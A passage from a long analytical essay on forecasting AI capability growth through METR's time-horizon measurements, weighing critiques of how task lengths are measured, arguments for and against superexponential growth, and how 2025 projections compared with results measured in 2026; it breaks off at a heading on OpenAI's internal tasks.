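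METR did not comment before Witkin's essay appeared, but its other publications address parts of the objection. METR acknowledges that it timed people who were new to each task, so its times probably overestimate how long an expert would need. Kwa also accepts that the best engineers would be faster, and thinks it matters most that METR measures every task the same way.

Kwa and colleagues found some evidence that time horizons can still be informative if read as the hours a task takes someone new to the code. On problems from METR's own code, AI success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times, but were lower than those predicted from the maintainers' much shorter times.

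Witkin's third objection is that AI systems may have seen the answers. He identified 35 of the HCAST task families in the original study, of which 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks without public solutions. METR's audit answers this objection fairly well, since removing the public tasks barely changed most horizons. But the audit cannot rule out a subtler effect from companies training on tasks similar to METR's.

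In the comments on Transformer, which published the essay, one reader wrote that the chart clearly contains some useful information. Witkin answered that the "proper update is zero". He accepted that AI is improving at software engineering, but thought the noise made it impossible to learn how much or how fast. He also dismissed similar trends on other benchmarks because many of them use guesses of how long tasks take humans, and because AI companies train for those benchmarks too.

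This criticism also applies to *weirdml time horizons*, which found a doubling time of about five months on a different benchmark. A language model estimated how long the tasks take humans, and the data begin only in 2023. Still, errors in these estimates do not necessarily make the doubling time wrong. Shared errors could explain the agreement between benchmarks only if they changed with task length in a similar way on each one.

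### When an error changes the doubling time

Defenders of the chart often say that its trend would survive even if the absolute times were wrong. Whether they are right depends on how the error varies with task length. Suppose the measured length m of a task depends on its true length t as follows:

m = c × tᵏ

Taking logarithms gives

log₂ m = log₂ c + k × log₂ t

If k is 1, every measured length is wrong by the same factor, c. This leaves the slope unchanged and shifts the arrival date by log₂ c doubling times. The 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler considered would shift it by 1.2 doubling times, or about eight months if the doubling time is seven months.

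If k is greater than 1, METR overstates the length of long tasks more than that of short ones, so the slope is too steep and the true doubling time is k times the measured one. The next table compares the two kinds of error for an invented measured horizon that doubles every seven months. In the last column, k is 4/3.

| Month | Measured horizon | True horizon if every task is half as long as measured | True horizon if the error grows with length |
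|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| 7 | 2 hours | 1 hour | 1.7 hours |
| 14 | 4 hours | 2 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 21 | 8 hours | 4 hours | 4.8 hours |
| 28 | 16 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Further wait for 167 hours | 24 months | 31 months | 41 months |

At month 28, the true horizon is eight hours under either kind of error, so checking the latest model alone would not distinguish them. But the growing error adds 17 months to the wait, compared with seven for the constant error. The difference would be larger for a more distant threshold.

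Witkin thinks METR's errors probably grow with task length. Someone with the right expertise could finish a very short task only slightly faster than METR's testers did, but might finish a long one much faster. If so, the true doubling time is longer than METR's estimate.

Kwa replies that the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so even an error that grows with length would not change the doubling time much. The formula supports this for the long-run trend. If METR measured its shortest tasks correctly but overstated the lengths of its longest ones fivefold, with the error growing steadily in between, k would be 1.21 and the long-run doubling time would be about 238 days instead of 196. Growth would be noticeably slower but still rapid.

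Errors in task length affect the recent trend more because it covers a smaller range of lengths. In the table, even a twofold error at the top of the range makes the true doubling time a third longer than the measured one. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out that most of METR's longer tasks have no human timings, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could make the 2025 speedup in progress look larger or smaller than it was. Forecasts that start from a doubling time of around four months depend on this part of the data.

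Other errors would make recent progress look too slow. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* says that testers could abandon tasks they struggled with, that most of them effectively had to stop after eight hours, and that METR averaged only the times from successful attempts. These rules leave out the slowest people, probably more often on long tasks than on short ones. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may also have given harder tasks to stronger testers, which would make those tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler's finding that the doubling time changes by less than 10% does not account for this bias, because testing for it requires data that METR had not released.

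METR could find out whether its estimates of task length are too high or too low by timing more people on the long tasks, including engineers who already know the code. That would be expensive, because each successful attempt takes a skilled person about a working day or more.

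## Theoretical arguments about the shape of the curve

More human timings would make METR's data points more accurate, but nobody can time a person on a century-long project. Forecasters have to rely on theory to predict how horizons will grow at such lengths. The AI 2027 forecasters defend superexponential growth by arguing that a sufficiently capable AI would have an infinite time horizon and that the skills needed for one long project also help with others. Critics question both arguments, and some argue that limits on training data, computing power or automation will slow growth instead.

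### The argument from infinite horizons

METR's original paper contains a short version of this argument, and Lifland expanded it in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. It has four steps:

1. Developers will eventually build an AI that is better than human coders at tasks of every length.
2. This AI will succeed at 80% or more of tasks, however long they are, so its 80% horizon is infinite.
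3. Developers will reach this AI with a finite amount of effective compute.
4. Exponential growth gives a finite horizon for any finite amount of effective compute, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential.

Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI can have an infinite horizon without having unlimited ability. It only has to complete the tasks that human experts can complete, including those that take them a very long time.

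titotal found the idea of an infinite horizon unreasonable. Taken literally, titotal wrote, it would mean a task that a person could finish only with infinite time. Even 80% success on thousand-year tasks would require an extremely powerful AI.

Lifland replied that the length of a task can mean two things. One is its intrinsic difficulty, such as the number of steps it takes. There is always a harder task in that sense, so an infinite horizon seems absurd. METR instead measures length by how long people take. By that measure, an AI has an infinite horizon if it can reliably do everything people can, and no task has to be infinitely long.

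This answers titotal's objection, but it also means that Lifland's case for superexponential growth depends on measuring AI ability in human hours. His best guess is that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, will rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. That is equivalent to only exponential growth in horizons.

Step 2 is weaker than it looks because an AI can outperform people at a task and still fail it most of the time. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, gave the example of a kind of task that only one person in 10,000 can do in an hour and that an AI completes 30% of the time. The AI is far more reliable than people, but its 50% horizon is under an hour because METR bases task lengths only on successful human attempts. AI 2027's original write-up had raised a similar doubt and left open whether horizons would ever become infinite.

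In a later defence, Lifland imagines human coders working 100 times faster than normal, so that they could make 100 attempts in the time an ordinary coder needs for one. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. With a millionfold speedup, a chance of 1.6 in a million per attempt would give an 80% chance of at least one success. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the coders can tell when one has succeeded. Both assumptions are doubtful for long projects. The attempts may not be independent, for example, because someone who chose a bad design once may well choose it again.

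Lifland accepts that success might eventually fall below 80% at some enormous task length, though he thinks this is much less likely than an infinite horizon. He suggests that growth might have to be superexponential even in that case, because an exponential could not reach a horizon of, say, a million years by the date he expects superintelligence. But a million working years is 31 doublings from one hour, which would take 18 years at seven months per doubling, or about 10 years at four months. Someone who expects superintelligence in the 2040s could therefore accept both the million-year horizon and exponential growth.

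*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* avoids the problem in step 2 by comparing AI and human success rates at each task length, instead of requiring a fixed 80% success rate. An AI that outperforms people at every length then has an infinite horizon by definition, even if both usually fail the longest tasks. The post finds more support for superexponential growth on this measure than on METR's. But METR gives little weight to its data on human success rates, because the people it tested had poor incentives to finish long tasks.

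### From "eventually" to the next few years

Even if all four steps are right, they show only that growth will accelerate at some point. METR called the argument good in January 2026, but added that there is little data on how superexponential the growth will be.

Two forecasters could agree on when the horizon becomes infinite but disagree on when it reaches earlier thresholds. Suppose the horizon is now one hour, the next doubling will take six months, and both forecasters expect an infinite horizon in 60 months. One expects each doubling to take 10% less time than the last, starting immediately. The other expects eight doublings of six months each, after which every doubling takes a third less time than the one before. The horizon reaches 256 hours, roughly Jurkovic's threshold for a superhuman coder, after 34 months in the first forecast and 48 months in the second.

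Some people expect late acceleration. In a discussion of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, one critic predicted that growth would stay exponential until the last few doublings. The author replied with theoretical arguments and a statistical comparison of curves, but both concerned horizons measured against human success rates.

Lifland thinks a sudden change from exponential growth to an infinite horizon is possible but unlikely. He expects AI to improve most on the longest tasks, gradually flattening the curve of success against task length. He told AXRP in 2026 that this did not seem to be happening yet. METR's audit also gives little support for it, since the curve that best predicted its results had the same slope for every AI.

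### The argument from long-task skills

Lifland also gives a reason for growth to accelerate sooner. People carry out long projects by breaking them into parts, attempting a part, and then either moving on or revising the plan. This takes skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, which are useful many times in almost every long project. A one-minute task depends more on specialized knowledge, such as a particular command, which may be of no use in the next task.

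Going from a one-minute horizon to a two-minute one requires an AI to learn many unrelated things, while going from 1,000 years to 2,000 mostly requires it to get better at a few general skills. Lifland expects progress on closely related skills to come more suddenly, so later doublings should need less effective compute. Based on his own coding experience, he thinks the effect becomes substantial for projects that take weeks to months.

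titotal doubts this even for people. An amateur can do a week-long job by following tutorials and copying code, but a year-long job requires someone with years of experience. The problem could be worse for language models, which learn from huge numbers of examples, because there are far fewer examples of long projects than of short ones.

In a comment quoted in *Updates from comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Lifland himself notes a related difficulty, which is that coding tasks lasting months often have no intermediate results that a program can easily check. This makes it hard to give an AI useful feedback during training.

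The disagreement is about whether an AI has to practise on long projects to become good at them. If planning skills learned on week-long projects carry over to year-long ones, the shortage of long examples matters little. If they don't, each doubling could be harder than the last, which would put the doubling difficulty factor, d, above 1. titotal asked the forecasters for a measurement of how much easier the later doublings are, but they have offered only estimates.

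### Lifland's estimates of d

The original value of 0.9 was a rough choice. AI 2027's write-up suggested that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be twice as easy as going from one hour to one week. Each of those steps is about six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is 0.53, so 0.9 is consistent with that suggestion, but both are guesses.

For the next model, Lifland first estimated the relative difficulty of different steps, then worked out what those estimates implied for d. The last column of the table converts his results back into difficulty, assuming a 40-hour working week and 50 working weeks a year.

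| Steps compared | Implied d | Difficulty of the longer step relative to the shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 hours, and 1 to 4 weeks | 0.93 | 68% |
| 1 to 4 weeks, and 1 to 4 years | 0.7 | 13% |

Making the estimates blind kept Lifland from adjusting them towards a preferred date, but they are still one person's intuitions. They also don't fit the model's formula, which uses the same d at every length. He tried other formulas and found none that was as simple and matched his intuitions better. The value of 0.7 backcast poorly and seemed to him too aggressive compared with other trends, so he settled on the median of 0.92.

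He now gives superexponential growth a probability of about 90%, up from 45% in the original model. The 90% includes values of d barely below 1, for which growth is only slightly faster than exponential. With d at 0.99, going from half an hour to a working year takes 11.4 times as much progress as the first doubling, compared with 12 times under exponential growth.

The exact value of d matters much more than whether it is below 1. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* reports that changing d from 0.92 to 1 in the AI Futures Model delays superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045.

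### The withdrawn argument about release delays

AI 2027's write-up had also argued that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. GPT-4 reportedly came out seven months after its initial training ended, and Grok 3 after one month. The forecasters thought that accounting for this would make growth look more superexponential.

titotal showed that it would make growth look slower. Suppose a company releases one model seven months after training and a later model one month after training, with the releases 24 months apart. The company finished training the two models 30 months apart. If the horizon doubled four times between them, the doubling time is 7.5 months by training date, compared with 6 months by release date.

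The effect on the shape of the curve depends on when the delays shrank. If they shrank steadily throughout the period, a straight line on a logarithmic chart would stay straight. If they shrank only recently, part of the apparent recent speedup would come from models being released sooner. The argument also assumed that GPT-4 was as capable when its initial training ended as it was at release, which titotal doubted. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

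### Slower growth in computing power

The forecasters also expect some forces to slow the trend. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) lists possible limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) considers AI that builds its own successors ever faster. If each generation takes some minimum time to build, superexponential growth turns back into very fast exponential growth and then stops at a ceiling.

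Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much a shortage of computing power would delay progress. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C the computing power used for training, A the efficiency of the algorithms, and E the computing power used for experiments. β plays the same role as in Kwa's model, and a higher λ means that extra experiments help more. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of the total, then

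growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of computing power

γ measures how strongly the horizon responds to more training compute when the algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues inferred that γ is constant because horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. If the growth rate of compute halves, that of horizons halves too, and a doubling time of seven months becomes 14 months.

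To test this, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share the same algorithms. They estimated γ at about 0.45, which means ten times as much training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. A single slope fitted both families fairly well, although gains levelled off slightly for the largest models. The researchers did not consider the evidence decisive.

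They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth in computing power slows from about 2028. This moved the date of a one-month 50% horizon from 2029 to 2033, and delayed a one-month 80% horizon by seven years. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. When the researchers allowed γ to decline, as the levelling-off suggests it might, the delay to a one-week 50% horizon grew from two years to seven.

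The historical evidence for this model is weak. Any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same years will appear proportional, whether or not one causes the other. The comparison within model families supports the claim that training compute has an effect, but doesn't test whether experiments determine how fast algorithms improve. The model also assumes that computing power, not labour, limits research. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving growth in computing power still cuts horizon growth by about 45%. But the model would stop applying if AI labour began to speed up research by itself.

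A constant γ also means that d is exactly 1, which is the point in dispute. Suppose the first doubling takes five months, the target is 12 doublings away, and the growth rate of effective compute halves after 30 months. If d is 1, the slowdown delays the target by 30 months. If d is 0.92, the delay is less than 10 months, because most of the progress comes before the slowdown. If Lifland is right about d, the published delays are too long.

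### Amdahl's law

Progress could also be slower if AI automates most of AI research but not all of it. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, says that if AI does a share f of the original work s times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The speedup cannot exceed 1/(1 − f), however large s becomes. If people still do 1% of the work at their old speed, the limit is a factor of 100.

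In April 2025, Steve Newman applied Amdahl's law to the AI 2027 scenario in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. The scenario estimates how long humans alone would take to move between milestones after the superhuman coder, and how much AI would speed up research at each milestone. The last column gives the most work that could remain at human speed under Amdahl's law.

| Milestone | Years from the previous milestone, humans only | Research speedup | Most work that can stay at human speed |
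|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | not applicable | 5 | 20% |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 | 25 | 4% |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 250 | 0.4% |
| Superintelligence | 95 | 2,000 | 0.05% |

With these speedups, 117 years of human work take less than two years. Newman argued that developing AI involves many kinds of work, including collecting data, designing tests and consulting experts in other fields, and that AI is unlikely to speed up all of them that much. In reply to a simpler version of this objection, the forecasters had argued that AI could compensate for slow experiments by choosing better ones. Newman doubted that it could get around every bottleneck this way.

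Another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, answered that the milestones already rule out such bottlenecks. A superhuman AI researcher must be at least as good as people at whatever task would otherwise hold research back, and it works 30 times faster. If the slowest 1% of the work speeds up 30-fold, the limit on the overall speedup rises from 100-fold to 3,000-fold. Greenblatt thought a shortage of computing power for experiments was a more serious constraint, and he still considered AI 2027's speedups too high.

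Newman accepted the point about definitions and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. He now questioned how soon AI could reach the milestones. He argued that an AI with no weak point in research would be close to superhuman at nearly everything, and that developers would have to build it without its help.

Amdahl's law still applies before the superhuman coder arrives, when AI can do only part of the work. In his simpler model for METR, Kwa assumed that 25% to 50% of research tasks were automated in January 2026, which limits the speedup to between 1.33 and 2 times. In the AI Futures Model, by contrast, AI automates all coding at a finite level of effective compute, because the model's S-curve has a ceiling of 105%. Kwa considered that number somewhat arbitrary. Lifland recalled that even unlimited coding labour speeds up research only about 15-fold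 in the AI Futures Model, because experiments still need computing power.

### What theory can settle

Theory can show that a forecaster cannot consistently expect both an infinite horizon at a finite level of effective compute and exponential growth all the way there, but it does not show which belief to give up. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* suggests that the conflict is mostly evidence that AI's current trajectory doesn't lead to superintelligence. Lifland's argument is not circular, because he has other reasons to expect superintelligence, but it gives someone who doubts that premise no reason to accept a d below 1.

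Choosing a value for d still depends on judgement. Filan asked Lifland whether someone with different intuitions could fit the past equally well and put the infinite horizon in 2045 instead of 2027. Lifland said this problem is unavoidable until researchers find a trend and broadly agree on how to extend it.

Future data could test some of the theories. If Whitfill and colleagues are right, horizon growth should slow when growth in computing power slows. OpenAI projects that slowdown only from about 2028, so until then the Whitfill model gives almost the same forecast as METR's straight line.

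## How recent projections compared with later results

Forecasters can already score the projections they published in early 2025, because METR has since measured more than a year of newer models. A prediction published before the results is a stronger test than any fit, because someone fitting a curve has already seen the data and can change the parameters, the type of curve or the first year included until the line passes close to the points. In a published projection these choices are fixed, so new results can prove it wrong.

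A correct prediction is stronger evidence for a curve when rival curves predicted something else. The two curves titotal fitted gave 80% horizons of 46 and 66 minutes for April 2026. A measurement of 55 minutes would have been consistent with both, so it would not have helped to choose between them.

### METR's seven-month trend

In February 2025 the leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of about one hour. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview fourteen months later, in April 2026. At seven months per doubling, the horizon should have doubled twice by then, to about four hours. METR added the model to its chart on May 8, 2026, at 16 hours or more. Growing from one hour to 16 in those 14 months takes four doublings, or one every 3.5 months.

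The lower bound of METR's time horizon estimate for Mythos Preview is 8.5 hours. Even that value is 3.1 doublings above one hour, which implies a doubling time of about 4.5 months. The shortest doubling time in METR's original 95% interval, 171 days, would have given 5.6 hours.

The next table adds two faster rates that had also been published by April 2025. All three projections start from one hour in February 2025.

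| Model | 7 months (METR's long-run rate) | 4.5 months (AI 2027) | 104 days (METR's rate for 2024 models) | Measured 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.8 hours | 2.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 4.0 hours | 6.2 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3.3 hours | 6.3 hours | 11 hours | 12 hours (5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 4.0 hours | 8.6 hours | 17 hours | at least 16 hours (8.5 to 55) |

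The first two measurements come from METR's older tasks. The measurement for Claude Opus 4.5 is the 4 hours 50 minutes discussed in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Both models score somewhat higher on the newer tasks.

The long-run rate was too slow in every row, and its error grew from about 20% to at least fourfold. For that rate to hold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon would have to be two hours and Mythos Preview's only 8.5 hours, which gives a doubling time of 6.7 months. METR's estimates for the two models would then have to be wrong in opposite directions, although most errors in its horizons are shared between models. Forecasters who extended the recent burst of faster growth came closer, although titotal reasonably argued in 2025 that it might not last.

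The four rows are not independent tests, because the models attempted many of the same tasks and each horizon includes the growth before it. METR also doesn't measure every leading model, and it had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 when it last updated its log in May.

Mythos Preview is a much weaker test of the estimates METR published in January 2026. If time horizons grew from Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours at METR's doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days, they would reach about 9, 12 and 17 hours five months later. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about that update, put the recent doubling time at 3.5 months, which would give 14 hours. All four values lie within the interval for Mythos Preview.

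### The AI 2027 curves

AI 2027's time-horizon model used 80% horizons. With median inputs, it implied a horizon of about 28 minutes for August 2025 and just under an hour for December. GPT-5 reached 25 minutes that August, up from 20 minutes for the previous leaders. In a discussion on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), one reader called this strong evidence against the superexponential model, because AI 2027's graph showed four hours by the end of the year. GPT-5's result did count heavily against the line on that graph, but Lifland had drawn the line separately from the simulation.

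The table gives the model's two main curves, starting from 15 minutes in April 2025 with a first doubling time of 4.5 months. It leaves out AI's help with research, which would raise the later values slightly.

| Date | AI 2027 exponential | AI 2027 superexponential | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 28 minutes | 28 minutes | 25 minutes (GPT-5) |
| February 2026 | 1 hour 10 minutes | 1 hour 18 minutes | about 1 hour 10 minutes (Claude Opus 4.6) |
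| April 2026 | 1 hour 35 minutes | 1 hour 55 minutes | 3 to 4 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) |

The last measurement comes from gentic.news' *Superforecasters Predicted 3-4h AI Task Horizons by Year-End*, an AI-written article that relies on a post by the academic Ethan Mollick. If the article is right, Mythos Preview was above both AI 2027 curves and about three to five times as high as the two curves titotal had fitted to the older data. METR's seven-month doubling time, starting from 15 minutes in February 2025, would have given one hour.

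This result supports the 4.5-month starting rate, which titotal had criticized. It gives almost no support to the superexponential part of the model, because the exponential version did nearly as well.

The curves predict progress on real work less accurately than progress on benchmarks. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the 80% horizon on work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the AI 2027 scenario predicted. The table covers only benchmark tasks, so its results and Naam's can both be right.

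AI 2027 also predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the end of August 2025. According to a comment on tdo's page, the best score was about 64% when the scenario came out and 75% that August. The score therefore rose about half as much as predicted.

Slow progress on benchmarks in 2025 had helped push the forecasters' dates later, but by November 2026 Kokotajlo had changed his mind again. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as saying that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, seemed likely in 2027 "after all", a forecast that nobody can check yet.

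### Forecasts for the end of 2026

People who forecast without an explicit curve also expected slower growth. Gentic.news reports that in early May 2026, leading superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests) predicted that the longest 80% horizon at the end of the year would be 3 to 4 hours. According to the article, Mythos Preview reached that range in late May, but METR dates the measurement to May 8 in its log, so it may have come only days after the forecast.

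The forecasters' answer is close to what the old trend would give. Growing from Claude Opus 4.6's 70 minutes in February to 3 or 4 hours in December takes 1.4 to 1.8 doublings in ten months, or one every 5.6 to 7.3 months. The forecasters were probably also unlucky with the timing. Anthropic had already announced Mythos Preview when they answered, so they underestimated an existing model as well as the pace of future progress.

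Even the forecaster mentioned earlier who had allowed for the recent acceleration may have been too cautious. METR's estimate for Mythos Preview passed that forecast's 20th percentile (a 50% horizon of 15 hours) almost eight months before the date the forecast was for.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a useful comparison for time horizons because it draws on many benchmarks, while time horizons come from one organisation's tasks. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the index, reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

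Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. That was five points above the previous record of 169, set by GPT-6 Astra, or about four months of progress at 14 points a year. Epoch AI soon found that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2. It considered Fable 5.2 ahead of the earlier trend, but one or two models are too few to establish a new slope.

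The index also shows a break in trend around the time reasoning models arrived. In a late-2026 post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist estimates that the slope roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024 and was about constant before and after. This fits a switch to faster steady growth better than continuous acceleration. It also helps explain why METR's long-run doubling time, fitted mostly to older models, stopped matching new results so quickly.

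Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration at about the same time on other measures, but none on an index built from WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark. Models taking that test have only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests companies' recent training has not focused on. If so, the acceleration may be concentrated in the kinds of work that companies train for, and ECI and METR's chart may agree partly because both include such work.

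Mythos Preview looks less exceptional on ECI than on METR's chart. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* cites a graph by Naam on which the model was not far from the existing trend.

Anthropic's own version of the index includes models the company has not released. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which places METR's result several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline.

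Outsiders can check little of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Infobae reports in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) that METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, the later speedup would look larger than it was.

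nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 break came mostly from OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. Both companies may have made the same one-time gain from reasoning training at different times. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fit Anthropic's scores well.

Mother Jones reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a similar index. If AI's help with research is the main cause of the faster progress at Anthropic, the slope should keep rising as the models improve. If the cause is a late gain from reasoning training, the slope should stay steady at its new level.

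### The break in pretraining loss

A second check uses pretraining loss instead of benchmarks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower values are better. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* published this loss, as log-perplexity, for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose from about 37% at 0.99 to 47% at 0.76.

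Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two joined straight lines to these data for METR, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one.

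The acceleration is more surprising in light of scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing power used in training. In a standard form,

L = E + k × C^(−a)

where L is the loss, C is effective compute, k and a are positive constants, and E is the part of the text that no model can predict. If C grows by the same factor every year, the gap between L and E shrinks by the same percentage every year. The yearly fall therefore gets smaller, which is why standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

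Nobody knows E, but if it were 0.5 and the loss started at 0.90, a fall of 0.022 in a year would close 5.5% of the gap between the loss and E, and a fall of 0.156 in a year would close 39%. The logarithm of effective compute would have to grow almost nine times as fast to produce the larger fall.

OpenAI attributed the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, although AI had contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, similarly explains that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the benefits of two years of research at once.

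From GPT-3.5 in 2022 to GPT-4 in March 2023, the loss fell by about 0.08 in at most 15 months, or at least 0.06 a year. That is nearly three times METR's average for the whole period before the break. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was then little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The slow slope averages the early fall with this long pause, so some of the sevenfold increase in slope reflects the end of the pause. A forecaster who extended the new slope for years would be assuming that OpenAI could keep making such gains without another backlog to draw on.

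Measurement problems could also exaggerate the break. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces after GPT-4, and Zvi notes a concern that the published values may not correct for this. If the newer pieces are longer and therefore harder to predict, the change would have hidden some of the progress made before 2026. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI scaling, suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact, but Zvi doubts it.

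Even a real break in the loss curve would not translate directly into time horizons. Loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but the 50% horizon grew from 4 minutes to about 6 hours. Most of that progress came from training after pretraining, which loss does not capture. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and noted the same limitation. Kaplan considers loss useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and write code.

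### What one or two years can decide

The results since February 2025 are enough to reject the seven-month doubling trend as a forecast for this period, but they do not show whether growth is fast exponential or superexponential. In the table, all three curves start at a 50% horizon of one hour, and each doubling on the last curve takes 10% less time than the previous doubling.

| Time since February 2025 | Exponential, 7 months | Exponential, 4.5 months | Superexponential, starting at 4.5 months |
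|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 hours | 6.3 hours | 7.7 hours |
| 2 years | 11 hours | 40 hours | 150 hours |
| 3 years | 35 hours | 256 hours | about 20 working years |

The two faster curves differ by about 20% after one year and almost fourfold after two, which is still less than the width of METR's interval for Mythos Preview. The difference grows far larger in the third year, but METR would need a way to measure horizons that long to detect it. Newsroom America reports that METR's November 2026 update found growth on automatically checkable tasks was still exponential.

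The recent speedup might also be temporary. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that companies were rapidly increasing the computing power they used for reinforcement learning on tasks a program can grade. Once this use caught up with pretraining, it could no longer grow so much faster than total computing power. The post estimated that the effect might put time horizons less than a year ahead of the old trend, in which they doubled every seven months. If Mythos Preview's horizon was 16 hours, it was already 14 months ahead of that trend. A horizon of 8.5 hours would put it less than eight months ahead, so the post's estimate is consistent with this result only if the true horizon was near the bottom of METR's range.

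If the gain is temporary, growth should return to its earlier rate. Starting from 16 hours in April 2026, a seven-month doubling time gives 64 hours by June 2027, while a 3.5-month doubling time gives 256 hours. By April 2028 the two projections would differ by a factor of about 11, which is enough to distinguish them even with errors as large as those for Mythos Preview.

### From a benchmark trend to a milestone date

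A forecaster can predict horizons correctly for two years and still be wrong about when a superhuman coder will arrive. The thresholds in AI 2027 are far beyond anything METR has tested. Starting from an 80% horizon of 3.5 hours in April 2026, exponential growth gives these dates:

| Doubling time | 1.5 months of work (Jurkovic) | 10 years of work (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | early 2028 | late 2029 |
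| 4.5 months | August 2028 | December 2030 |

Choosing between the two doubling times changes the date by about six months for Jurkovic's threshold and a year for Lifland's. Choosing between the thresholds changes it by about two years or more, and new points on METR's chart do not show which threshold is right. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* warned in 2025 that readers were wrongly treating METR's trend as a prediction of when AI could replace most workers.

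Success on the test tasks may also not carry over to the job. Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low standard for reliable work, and that tasks lasting a day or two leave out projects that software engineers oversee for months or years. METR's newer tests somewhat support this concern. Newsroom America reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, even as their time horizons on checkable tasks kept growing. That weakness might not undermine a forecast of automated coding, but anyone forecasting automated research also has to explain how AI will learn to choose which questions are worth pursuing.

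## Evidence from work inside AI companies

METR's tasks are a proxy for the work that forecasters care about. In 2026, AI companies began to publish records of that work. OpenAI and Google reported how often AI succeeds at tasks their researchers give it, and Anthropic let METR study how quickly its models improve. AI still fails at most of OpenAI's internal tasks that would take a person more than two hours, but progress at Anthropic seems to have doubled in speed.

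### OpenAI's records of internal tasks

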